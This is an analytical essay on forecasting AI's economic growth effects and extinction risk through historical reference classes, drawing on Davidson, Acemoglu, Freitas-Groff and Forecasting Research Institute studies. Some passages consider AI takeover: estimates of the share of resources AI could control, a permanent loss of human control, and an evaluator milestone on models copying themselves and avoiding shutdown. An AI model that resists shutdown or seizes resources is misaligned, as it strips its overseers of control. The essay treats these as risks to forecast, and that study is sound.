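*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness. For most of history, new ideas such as better farming methods produced more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Suppose every 100 ideas let the population double. A small population might need 3,000 years to come up with the first 100. Twice as many people might need only 1,000 years for the next 100, and the doubling after that might take 300.

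This loop broke around 1880, when people in richer countries began having fewer children even though they could afford more. New ideas now made people richer without making them more numerous. Growth stopped speeding up soon afterward, as it should have if the loop had been driving the acceleration. Income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2% a year ever since.

AI could restore the feedback loop, because an economy can build workers if the workers are computers. Higher output would pay for more computers and so for more AI workers. They would produce more output and new ideas, including ideas for better chips and software, which would let each computer run more AI workers. Ordinary machines can't sustain this loop because they need people to use them. Another billion laptops would help the people who need one most, but after ten billion there would be nobody left to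 use more. AI that could do a person's job on a laptop would remove that limit.

The loop makes growth accelerate because workers can all use the same idea at once, while machines have to be divided among them. Roodman illustrates this with an economy that has one unit each of workers, equipment, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In a generation it doubles all four inputs. Doubling the workers, equipment and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy can now invest four times as much, so in the next generation it adds four units of each input, bringing each to six. Output rises to 36 units, a ninefold increase, compared with a fourfold increase in the first generation.

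All this depends on AI replacing people in nearly every job, including research and the running of factories. If some essential tasks still need humans, those tasks will hold back the rest. Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at 10% or more. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that human-level AI arrives early enough by a chance of more than one in three that explosive growth follows. The first number comes from AI forecasts, including his own estimate of when AGI would arrive, not from economic history. He also gave at least a 25% chance that growth slows until the economy doubles only about every 50 years.

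### The case for steady growth

Most economists start from the last century or so, for which the data are far better. In a survey Davidson found, every expert was at least 90% confident that income per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average up to 2100, and their average forecast was 2.1%. But the organisers had first shown them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and asked a warm-up question about recent US growth. The organisers did not show them growth over the previous 10,000 years or ask about AI. The forecasts may therefore partly reflect the reference class the organisers chose, as well as the experts' own beliefs about the century.

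The best-known low estimate for AI comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, and it uses no historical class at all. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he multiplied the share of work that AI will take over or assist within ten years by the amount it will save on that work. About 20% of tasks in the US economy, weighted by wages, were exposed to AI. He assumed that firms would find it worthwhile to use AI for about 23% of those, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI would cut labor costs on such tasks by about 27%, and because labor is a little over half of total costs, the overall saving was about 15%. The sum is then

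0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7% over the whole decade. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, report the result as about 0.07 percentage points a year. It refers to total factor productivity, which is the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labor and equipment.

The inputs describe the chatbots of about 2023 and are open to dispute, but changing them doesn't bring the answer anywhere near explosive growth. If firms used AI for every exposed task, the gain would be about 3% over ten years. If they used it for every task in the economy at the same saving, the gain would be 15%, or about 1.4% a year. Acemoglu's formula counts a saving once for each task. It has no loop in which savings pay for more AI workers who find further savings, and without one, no plausible set of numbers gives 30% a year. A defender of Davidson would say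 that Acemoglu left out the only part that matters. Acemoglu could reply that AI would not be doing most of the world's research in the decade he was forecasting.

### Too few revolutions, or too short a window

Forecasters who rely on the last 150 years can fairly object that the rival reference class has hardly any members. Only the moves to farming and to industry have left data that historians can use, and much of that is guesswork. World output seems to have grown faster after the year 1 than before it, but the difference could arise if the population estimate for that year is off by a factor of 1.5. In a discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built one of the statistical models conceded that "the data are so bad" that elaborate mathematics might be no better than an argument in words.

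Most papers on the Industrial Revolution attribute it to a single change in how people produced things, such as a move away from methods that depended on land, rather than to a feedback loop that accelerated over thousands of years. If they are right, the long acceleration is mostly one event, and a forecaster can't extrapolate from it.

The loop does have some independent support. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that had been cut off from one another since about 10,000 BC. Their ranking by population at that date matched their ranking by technology in 1500, as the theory predicts. With five regions, the chance of a perfect match by luck is 1 in 120. But the regions also differed in other ways. Eurasia seems to have had better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which might explain its technological lead even if its larger population had no effect.

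The opposite complaint is that 150 years is too short to contain a revolution. At the pace of Hanson's farming mode, an economist with 150 years of perfect records would have seen output rise by about 12%, with no sign that factories were coming. Davidson adds that steady growth is hard to explain. In most theories of technological progress, growth stays constant only if some quantity has exactly the right value, and otherwise it speeds up or falls toward zero. He takes this as a reason to suspect that the century of steady growth was a temporary phase.

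AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear which of the two records deserves more weight. Davidson would lean on the recent one for the near future and on the long one for later in the century. That is sensible, but past revolutions can't settle the main question, which is whether AI will be able to do nearly all human work, including research, or whether people will remain essential to some of it. Both sides could agree that growth will explode in the first case and won't in the second.

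### What forecasters expected in 2026

Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average. They forecast US economic growth, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

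In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms humans at most cognitive and physical work by 2030. Research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. These were the median forecasts of annual growth:

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
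| AI specialists | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' 2.5% is slightly higher than most government and private forecasts for the next few years, which are close to 2%. The rapid column is more surprising, because the median economist, asked to imagine machines that do most things better than people, predicted slower growth than the roughly 4% the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. The US population was growing faster then, so the forecast compares more favorably per person. About a quarter of the AI specialists forecast growth of 10% or more for the late 2040s, and 10% is a third of the rate that counts as explosive.

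In their written explanations of why powerful AI might raise growth so little, the economists most often said that it would spread slowly and unevenly. They compared it with electrification, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to show up in productivity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, several also doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has. Superforecasters relied on past growth rates more than any other group. Others gave reasons that don't depend on a comparison with earlier technologies, including shortages of power and chips, aging populations and trade wars.

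The survey also suggests that experts disagree about growth mostly because they differ over how much growth a given level of AI would bring, not over how likely rapid AI progress is. For the late 2040s, the first kind of difference accounted for 26% of the total variance in their growth forecasts, and the second accounted for 0.3%. Most of the rest was each expert's own uncertainty. Applying different reference classes to the same machines would produce this pattern, but so would different views about power plants or politics.

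The economists' forecasts warrant some caution. Only two of the 69 participants came from the group of famous economists the researchers had hoped to recruit, and participants were younger and less published than those who declined. Economists' views may also be changing. In a separate panel polled in February and early March 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, double the figure in the main survey, though the two groups differed in more than when they were polled.

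Economic statistics do not yet show whether AI will raise growth as the Industrial Revolution did. US output grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and total factor productivity by about 1%, both ordinary rates. Karger and colleagues reviewed the research up to early 2026 and found AI's effect on the whole economy hard to separate from normal fluctuations. The clearest signs of an effect were in employment. In the US occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% relative to other workers. Researchers in Denmark found a similar decline, but it was no larger at firms that had adopted AI, so something else may have caused it.

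Flat economic statistics fit the view that AI is like ordinary technologies, but they are weak evidence against Hanson's theory, in which growth can look normal until just before it accelerates. In the example he worked out in 2000, a new growth mode first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by about a twentieth, say from 4% to 4.2%. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. A government that waited for the data to confirm the theory would therefore have almost no time to act.

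### Labor, tax and social insurance

Forecasters who expect AI to be an ordinary technology tend to favor conventional policies. In the survey, 72% of the economists supported retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. They expected retraining to add about 2.8 million Americans to the workforce if AI progress was rapid. Only 37% of the economists supported a universal basic income, compared with 48% of the public, and only 14% supported a guaranteed job for everyone, compared with 57% of the public.

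An earlier disruption provides some evidence for retraining. Karger and colleagues cite a study finding that the US program for workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by more than a quarter of a year and raised a worker's total earnings by over $18,000. But the program helps people move to jobs that still exist. In the economists' rapid scenario, the share of adults in the labor force falls from 62% to 55% by 2050, and AI accounts for about ten million of the lost workers.

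Comparing AI to the Industrial Revolution points to larger reforms, because the Industrial Revolution eventually led to them. In May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended fair wages and workers' associations in the industrial age. He said the Church now faced "another industrial revolution" and developments in AI that threatened human dignity, justice and labor. The lesson of this analogy is that new machines can change workers' bargaining position and that institutions have to respond. It is not a growth forecast, and it would be just as apt if output never grew faster than 3%.

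In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a policy framework that proposes similar measures and ties them to how severe the disruption turns out to be. Karger and colleagues describe its proposals as ranging from modest training grants to new sources of tax revenue and sovereign wealth funds that would give the public a share in the returns on capital. A government could adopt such a plan without first deciding which historical comparison is right, provided it could tell in time which scenario it was in.

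The choice of comparison matters most for tax policy. Many governments tax wages heavily and let companies deduct the cost of machines, which encourages firms to automate and shrinks the tax base when they do. Legislators can take their time fixing this if AI is like the personal computer, but if AI workers replace human ones, it undermines the funding of pensions and unemployment insurance. In one model that Karger and colleagues cite, productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless the government redistributes the gains. Hanson similarly expected that human labor would no longer earn most income, and that owners of land and of machine-building companies would grow richer about as fast as the economy grew.

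### The first generations to industrialise

The Industrial Revolution made later generations rich, but it's much less clear what it did for the people who lived through it. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated that output per worker in Britain rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages, adjusted for prices, rose by only 12%. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Most of the gains went to the owners of capital. After 1840 wages began to keep up with output.

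Historians have argued over these figures for decades. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that workers' real wages roughly doubled in the first half of the nineteenth century, with most of the gain after 1820. Charles Feinstein replied in 1998 with new data on prices and earnings, and found that the standard of living of an average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Allen used Feinstein's wage estimates. Gregory Clark later produced a more optimistic series, so estimates of the pause's length and depth still depend on the choice of price index.

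Evidence on health mostly favors the pessimists, because life expectancy in the big industrial towns was very low and army recruits born in the second quarter of the century were shorter than those born earlier. Critics of the height data point out that the army may have attracted poorer men as civilian jobs improved.

It is harder to decide what to compare these workers with. England's population roughly doubled between 1780 and 1840, and the country was at war with France for much of that time, so wages might have fallen without factories. Someone who blames industry for the pause has to show that workers would have done better without it, and the wage series alone can't establish that.

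Even the pessimists' version of the Industrial Revolution is only a partial guide to AI. If AI made the economy change ten times as fast, a 60-year pause in wage growth might last six years, but parliaments would not pass laws ten times as fast. British wages eventually rose in an economy that still needed people to run factories, railways and offices. Davidson's route to explosive growth requires AI that can do those jobs, so a forecaster who accepts it cannot also count on wages recovering as they did after the first Industrial Revolution.

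## Extinction estimates from species, inventions and known threats

Forecasts of explosive growth assume that people will survive to share the output. In 2023 Freitas-Groff used reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AGI will kill everyone. As far as he knew, nobody had tried this before. He calculated the risk separately for five reference classes, and the averages range from about 1 in 15 to about 1 in 19,000.

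He describes the work as rough and non-academic and offers the figures only as priors. His own estimates are higher. The paper won one of two second prizes in a contest with 135 entries, but Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, cautioned that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries.

The table gives the weighted arithmetic mean for each class over the first 50 years of superhuman AGI.

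| Reference class | 50-year mean | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Newly capable species | 6.69% | Share of other species that die out after a more capable one arrives |
| Threatening inventions | 3.94% | Chance that a threatening invention ends humanity, given that none has so far |
| Product defects | 2.29% | Recalls of cars, drugs and meat, mixed with users' chances of dying from a defect |
| Current AI systems | 0.07% | Chance that AI kills 8 billion people, projected from accidents so far |
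| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | Chance of extinction from bioweapons, asteroids, exploding stars and similar causes |

### What the figures count

Only the species class contains any actual extinctions. The others use substitutes, and some are a long way from the event in question.

The 2.29% estimate for product defects averages very different quantities, including the 58.5% of car models that had a recall within 50 years, the 1.35% of new drugs that left the market over safety problems, and a chance of about 1 in 5 billion of dying from contaminated meat. Because it mixes recall rates with death rates, the average measures neither. Car recalls also concern harms far smaller than the end of civilisation. Recalls become more common as a society gets more careful, so stricter safety rules would raise the estimated risk from AI. Freitas-Groff considers this class the second least informative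 of those he examined.

He puts current AI systems last. In a public database of AI accidents, he found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI had killed anyone, and more reasonably fewer than ten. He fitted several statistical curves to the death tolls and extended them to 8 billion, though none passed a test of whether it fitted the data. The annual chance of 8 billion deaths was zero under the normal distribution, or bell curve, and as high as 1 in 10,000 under a Pareto distribution, which allows for rare and enormous disasters. The 0.07% comes from averaging results like these.

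It is also unclear what counts as one AI system. If every company, patent or publication counts as a separate system with its own small risk, the total risk rises with their number. He found that counting this way made the estimate ten to a hundred times higher than treating superhuman AGI as a single invention.

The figures for known threats rest on better evidence. The highest, 0.056% over 50 years, is for bioterrorism, and it assumes that the pattern linking small attacks to larger ones continues up to 8 billion deaths. Freitas-Groff suspects that the class as a whole gives too low a number for AI, because a machine with goals might search for survivors, unlike an asteroid. But the number could also be too high, because scientists have established that a large enough asteroid could kill everyone, and nobody has established that about AI.

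### Which species to count

Humans are the obvious example of a newly capable species, and their record is bad. Barnosky reports in *Megafauna Biomass Tradeoff as a Driver of Quaternary and Future Extinctions* that two-thirds of mammal genera (groups of closely related species) and half of species weighing more than 44 kg died out between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. The lost megafauna, or large animals, included mammoths, giant ground sloths and sabre-toothed cats.

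Freitas-Groff uses 50% as one base rate, but he also calculates an average across clever animals because the others, as far as he could find, have appeared without wiping out anything. There are eight living species of great ape, including humans. If humans caused all the extinctions and the other seven caused none, the average great ape species wiped out 50% ÷ 8, or 6.25%, of megafauna species. Spreading the same extinctions over about 450 primate species gives 0.11%. He repeats the calculation for genera (four among great apes and 72 among primates) and for the share of all mammal species that may disappear within the next century.

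| Animals at risk | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera | 67% | 16.8% | 0.93% |
| All mammal species, next 100 years | 15.9% | 2.0% | 0.035% |

The highest number in this table is almost 1,900 times the lowest, while the means for the five reference classes differ by a factor of about 1,200. The choice of a number within the species comparison can therefore change a forecast at least as much as the choice of reference class.

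There is a reasonable case for dividing, because greater intelligence alone is evidently not enough to make one species a danger to another. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet the fate of mice was never in the hands of chimpanzees. But AGI is by definition able to do what people do, including planning, making tools and passing on what it learns. If those abilities explain why humans were so destructive, then gorillas are not evidence about AGI, and humans are the only member of the class. Anyone who argues that AI would be a second intelligent species has to defend that narrower class. Freitas-Groff accepts that humans may be the case that matters, since the most destructive species is also the most intelligent.

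He also includes mammals that people introduced to islands. These mammals bring new abilities to a place without being especially clever. Each introduced predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by about 0.6 percentage points, while introduced plant-eaters didn't raise it.

The choice of victim species also matters. Svenning, Lemoine and colleagues (2024), in *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, found that 46 of the 57 land mammal species weighing a tonne or more (81%) have died out, while very few species weighing between 1 and 9 kg did. By weight, people belong with the megafauna, and Barnosky counts them there. But large animals breed slowly and were never very numerous, whereas 8 billion people are spread across every continent. Other human species might be a closer match, because they competed with *Homo sapiens* for the same food and land. Their record is hard to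 interpret, though. *Homo sapiens* may have helped drive the Neanderthals extinct but also had children with them, and climate may explain several of the other disappearances.

Climate used to be a serious rival explanation for the loss of the megafauna too, and if it were correct, we could learn little about intelligence from the 50%. The evidence now points strongly to people. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared the losses country by country and reached the conclusion in its title. A decade later, Svenning and colleagues reviewed the research and found little support for a major climate influence.

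Megafauna losses were worst where people arrived suddenly. Humans seem to have wiped out 62% to 80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived alongside humans or their ancestors for far longer. Freitas-Groff suggests this as an analogy for the worry that AI might become powerful very quickly. The analogy would be a reason to introduce capable AI gradually, though African animals had far longer to adapt than any proposed policy would give people.

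### Fifty years of a faster species

The megafauna took tens of thousands of years to disappear, so the record is not direct evidence about the first 50 years of AGI. Freitas-Groff adjusts for the difference in timescale in two ways. If AGI changes the world only as fast as a biological species does, the human-based rates fall to roughly zero, because early humans exterminated almost no species in their first 50 years. If the amount of thinking matters instead, 50 years may be enough for the full rates to apply. He estimated how many computations all human brains had performed by the time the megafauna died out, and judged that AI could do as many within 50 years.

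His average includes both versions. The conversion relies on a theory about what limits a powerful AI, so an inside-view judgment sits in the middle of the outside view, and it can move the human-based figures all the way from zero to their maximum. (The paper is also inconsistent about the result. Its summary gives 6.69% and a later passage gives 8.24%.)

Using a geometric mean instead of an arithmetic one also changes the answer, lowering the species figure from 6.69% to 0.52%. Three of the estimates above, 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%, show why. Their arithmetic mean is 18.8%, nearly all of it due to the 50%. For the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff first turns each probability into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The three odds are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011. He multiplies them and takes the cube root, which gives 0.042, or a probability of 4%. With this method,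 a very low estimate pulls the average down as strongly as a high one pulls it up. A single estimate of zero would make the mean zero, so he replaces zeros with the next lowest value.

The geometric mean, which some forecasters prefer for combining several people's opinions about the same question, is harder to justify here. If a forecaster thinks each of the three estimates has a one-third chance of being the right base rate, the overall risk is their arithmetic mean, 18.8%. A one-third chance of a 50% risk alone contributes almost 17 percentage points. The geometric mean makes more sense for someone who regards all three estimates as poor measurements of a single underlying rate.

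### Inventions that did not end the world

For inventions, Freitas-Groff had to estimate the probability of an event that has never happened, as Davidson did for AGI. He searched a list of historic inventions for those where he could construct a story about how they might cause an extinction-scale catastrophe. He then applied Laplace's method with a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, which adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure to the record instead of one of each.

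Here a "success" is an extinction. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the chance that the next one ends humanity is

0.5/(n + 1) = 1/(2 + 2n).

He counted past inventions in three ways. Grouping similar inventions gives nine categories, for which the formula gives a 5% chance. Counting each invention separately gives 81 inventions and a 0.6% chance. For the third count, he took the share of today's emerging technologies that people plausibly describe as extinction risks and assumed that the same share of past inventions would have looked just as threatening, which gives about seven inventions and a 6.3% chance. The 3.94% is a weighted average of the three estimates.

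Where there has been no extinction, the half an imaginary one supplies the entire numerator. Before the first threatening invention, the formula gives a 50% chance that it will kill everyone. After one harmless invention the chance is 25%, and after two it is 17%. Few people would have accepted such odds about gunpowder. A different prior leads somewhere else entirely, even with the same nine categories:

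| Prior | Chance before any invention | Chance after nine without an extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 50% | 9.1% |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 50% | 5% |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 1% | 0.1% |

The historical record provides little evidence about which row is right. Freitas-Groff calculated how high the extinction risk from each invention would have to be for a record of no extinctions to have a probability below 1%. If inventions are grouped into nine categories, each category would need a 40% risk, since 0.6 to the ninth power is about 0.01. If they are counted as 81 inventions, each would need a 5.5% risk. The record therefore rules out only very high risks, and any lower estimate depends on the forecaster's starting belief, or prior. He thinks the estimates from his chosen prior are too high and suggests treating them as something like an upper limit, partly because they ignore the hundreds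 of thousands of years that humans have already survived.

### Survivorship

If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so any list of past inventions must show zero human extinctions. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that people who rely on past frequencies will therefore systematically underestimate the probability of catastrophes that would have prevented them from existing.

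Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raise the same objection to treating the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but find a way around it. If events that destroy planets were common, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early, before disaster struck. The Earth formed fairly late. From this and the ages of other planets, they calculate that such events happen at most about once in a billion years.

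Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, tested how much the bias matters for our own species. If the yearly risk of extinction is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk were 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower, and probably below 1 in 87,000. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* suggests a risk of less than 1 in 870,000 a year, or under 0.006% in 50 years.

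They then supposed that humans could study their own past only after a further development such as language or science. Lucky survivors might then look back on a long history even if the risk had been high all along. But in most of their models this hardly changes the result. If extinction typically came after 1,000 years, the few humans who developed science would have done so unusually fast, and would look back on about 1,000 years, not 200,000. When science depends on a single chance step, the limits on the risk change by less than a factor of two, however slow that step is. The bias becomes severe only if science needs a long and nearly fixed amount of time, which the three researchers find implausible. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that using the historical record in this way involves no such bias at all.

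This helps the estimate from inventions somewhat. If each threatening category had carried a 40% risk, people would usually find themselves looking back on one or two such categories, not nine. But nine is still far too few to tell a 5% risk from a 0.1% one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues warn that their limits cover only natural risks and offer no similar guarantee against dangers our ancestors never faced. Nuclear weapons, for example, have existed for only about 80 years. The species class largely avoids survivorship bias, because people can count extinctions of other species, such as mammoths.

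### The share of resources AI would control

Besides extinction, Freitas-Groff estimated the share of resources now available to humans that AI would control after 50 years. His overall averages are 16% and 26%, depending on the type of mean. They include a figure for AI's share of the economy that must contain an error, because its average is below the bottom of its range. The means for the other three classes are 6% for newly capable species, 14% for major inventions and 20% for governments and companies.

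Governments and companies are on the list because they combine many people's minds and can do things no individual can. In the United States, government spending is about 44% of economic output, and companies own more than half of the world's assets by one measure. Such shares average 40%, which he halves to allow for the possibility that AI gains control slowly. The class also includes the 99.9% of people who are citizens of some state, though citizenship doesn't give a state control over everything a person has.

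The results are higher than those for extinction mainly because taking resources doesn't require killing anyone. Governments, for example, take resources through taxes. Inventions have also transformed the world several times but never ended it, so the count of past cases is above zero for transformation and the prior matters less.

In the species class, the resource figure of 6% is slightly below the extinction figure, largely because it depends on what counts as a resource. Humans use about half of the world's land, but humans and their livestock make up only 4% of animal biomass and 0.016% of all living matter. Freitas-Groff includes all of these and again divides by the number of apes or primates. Counting only extinctions, however, leaves out most of the decline in megafauna. *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna* used the genomes of 139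 living species to reconstruct their past numbers, and found that 91% of them had declined. The total abundance of megafauna fell by 92% to 95% over 50,000 years.

AI could control 20% of resources without harming people, for example by running a fifth of the economy on its owners' instructions, much as an autopilot flies a plane. The 20% figure is therefore not the probability of a takeover. A more frightening possibility is that people survive but can never regain control. Freitas-Groff expects the total risk of a permanent disaster, including that one, to lie between his extinction and resource figures. Rules designed only to prevent mass death could therefore miss a more likely kind of permanent disaster.

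### What the weights decide

Freitas-Groff combines the classes into an average extinction risk of 3.75% over 50 years, or 0.03% with geometric means. He chose the weights by judgment, giving the most to species, the next most to known threats and much less to the others. The risk from known threats is close to zero, so giving that class more weight pulls the average toward zero. Splitting the weight equally between species and known threats gives 3.3%, while putting 90% on known threats gives 0.7%.

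He concedes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large", but a very high estimate depends on the comparison with megafauna, the only one in which actual extinction rates reach 50%. Those rates carry over to the first 50 years of AGI only if humans are the sole example of a capable species and AGI has as much impact in a few decades as humans had in thousands of years. At the low end, an estimate near 0.005% depends on treating AGI like an asteroid, even though AGI can plan.

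A government wouldn't need a more exact estimate if it held AI to the one-in-a-million cancer risk that US regulators have used as a benchmark for what is acceptable. Even the mean for known extinction threats, 0.005%, is about 50 times that, so the government would have to act whichever of the five classes it preferred. But governments allow cars, which carry a far higher risk, because people value what cars do for them. A government that weighs the risk of AI against the medicines and income AI might bring has to know whether the risk is closer to 7% or to 0.005%, and for that it would have to look at the AI systems themselves.

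## Two forecasting studies of the disagreement over AI risk

Freitas-Groff got very different estimates of extinction risk by changing the reference class. Two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute offer some evidence on whether forecasters' large disagreements about AI risk also come from using different reference classes. In both studies, people with good forecasting records estimated a much lower risk than specialists who worry about AI, and months of debate did little to narrow the gap. The second study also found that the two groups started from different assumptions about history, but it could not show that those assumptions caused the disagreement.

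### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, climate, disease and related subjects. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes the two groups as having "distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity’s future".

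Nobody can wait until 2100 to reward a correct forecast about extinction. For long-range questions, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other participants will forecast. They also gave prizes for good written explanations. Participants first worked alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

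| Event | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Neither group persuaded the other much. Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap. When the organisers asked superforecasters to assume AGI or similarly transformative AI by 2070, their median estimate of extinction risk rose from about 0.2% to 1%, still a third of the experts' figure.

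Estimates this small also depend on how the question is worded. When the organisers surveyed the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, concedes that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

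### The 2023 collaboration

Some critics thought the tournament had failed to produce agreement because participants barely engaged with one another, or nobody there could make the case for AI risk well. The institute therefore ran a smaller and more demanding project in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds.

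The researchers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who in the tournament had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, whom they expected to put the risk above 10%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the study over eight weeks, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and each had to summarise the other's views.

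Both groups forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or world output below $1 trillion a year. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The groups also disagreed when the question allowed for more survivors. The concerned group's median for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%.

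Six concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one gave a reason that involved a reference class. That participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared.

### Questions that 2030 could settle

If the two sides disagreed mainly about the next few years, their views would soon converge as events unfolded. Participants and researchers proposed about 250 ideas for questions whose answers might narrow the disagreement, and the researchers tested the most promising. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and how high they would then rate the risk by 2100.

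The best question was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One pair of participants, known by the aliases Yael and Blake, illustrates the calculation. Yael, who was concerned, put the risk at 22.9%, and Blake, a sceptic, put it at 0.2%, so they were 22.7 percentage points apart. After a yes, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would hardly move, leaving them about 30.3 points apart. After a no, Yael would drop to 19.4%, leaving them about 19.2 points apart. Their combined estimate of the chance of a yes was 22%, so the gap they should expect is

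0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points.

So the answer would remove about one point of disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues measure disagreement on a logarithmic scale and put the reduction at about 5%. Nearly all of the expected reduction comes from Yael worrying less if nothing happens.

Part of this result follows from arithmetic. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently assign much more than a 10% chance to seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% already makes up the full 0.1%. The researchers also tested each question separately, so several surprises together might bring the sides closer.

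Still, some much-discussed milestones seemed to matter little. The median participant on each side would not have changed their estimate if US growth averaged 4% or more from 2023 to 2030. The concerned group put the chance of AI solving novel mathematical problems by 2030 at 10%, and the sceptics put it at 20%. AI has since disproved the Jacobian conjecture and solved problems posed by Erdős, so both estimates were probably too low. But the sceptics' median estimate for existential catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such problems and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned group's was 20% if it did and 24% if it didn't.

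Participants disagreed about how likely explosive growth was and what it would mean for AI risk. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Across both groups, ten people thought such growth would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought lower and four thought neither. Some thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, others that people could control powerful AI. So forecasters who agreed that AI would be another industrial revolution could still disagree about whether humanity would survive it.

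Participants put more trust in people like themselves. The researchers asked how participants' estimates of the risk would change if at least three of five named alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals people intend, halved their own. The median concerned participant's estimate would drop to 6%, and the median sceptic's would stay the same. If superforecasters came to put the risk of extinction at 5% or more, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1%.

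### What each side took as its default

The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. They pointed out that new technologies take longer to develop and adopt than enthusiasts expect, and that earlier fears, such as computers failing in the year 2000, mostly did not come true. The concerned group began by comparing advanced AI to the arrival of humans, after which large mammals died out on most continents.

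A concerned participant with the alias Teshi called the resulting styles of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure". In the first, sceptics listed the things that would have to go wrong for everyone to die and multiplied their probabilities. In the second, concerned participants listed the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive and multiplied those probabilities. If each list has five independent items, each with a 50% chance, the sceptics' method gives about a 3% chance of extinction and the concerned participants' method gives about 97%.

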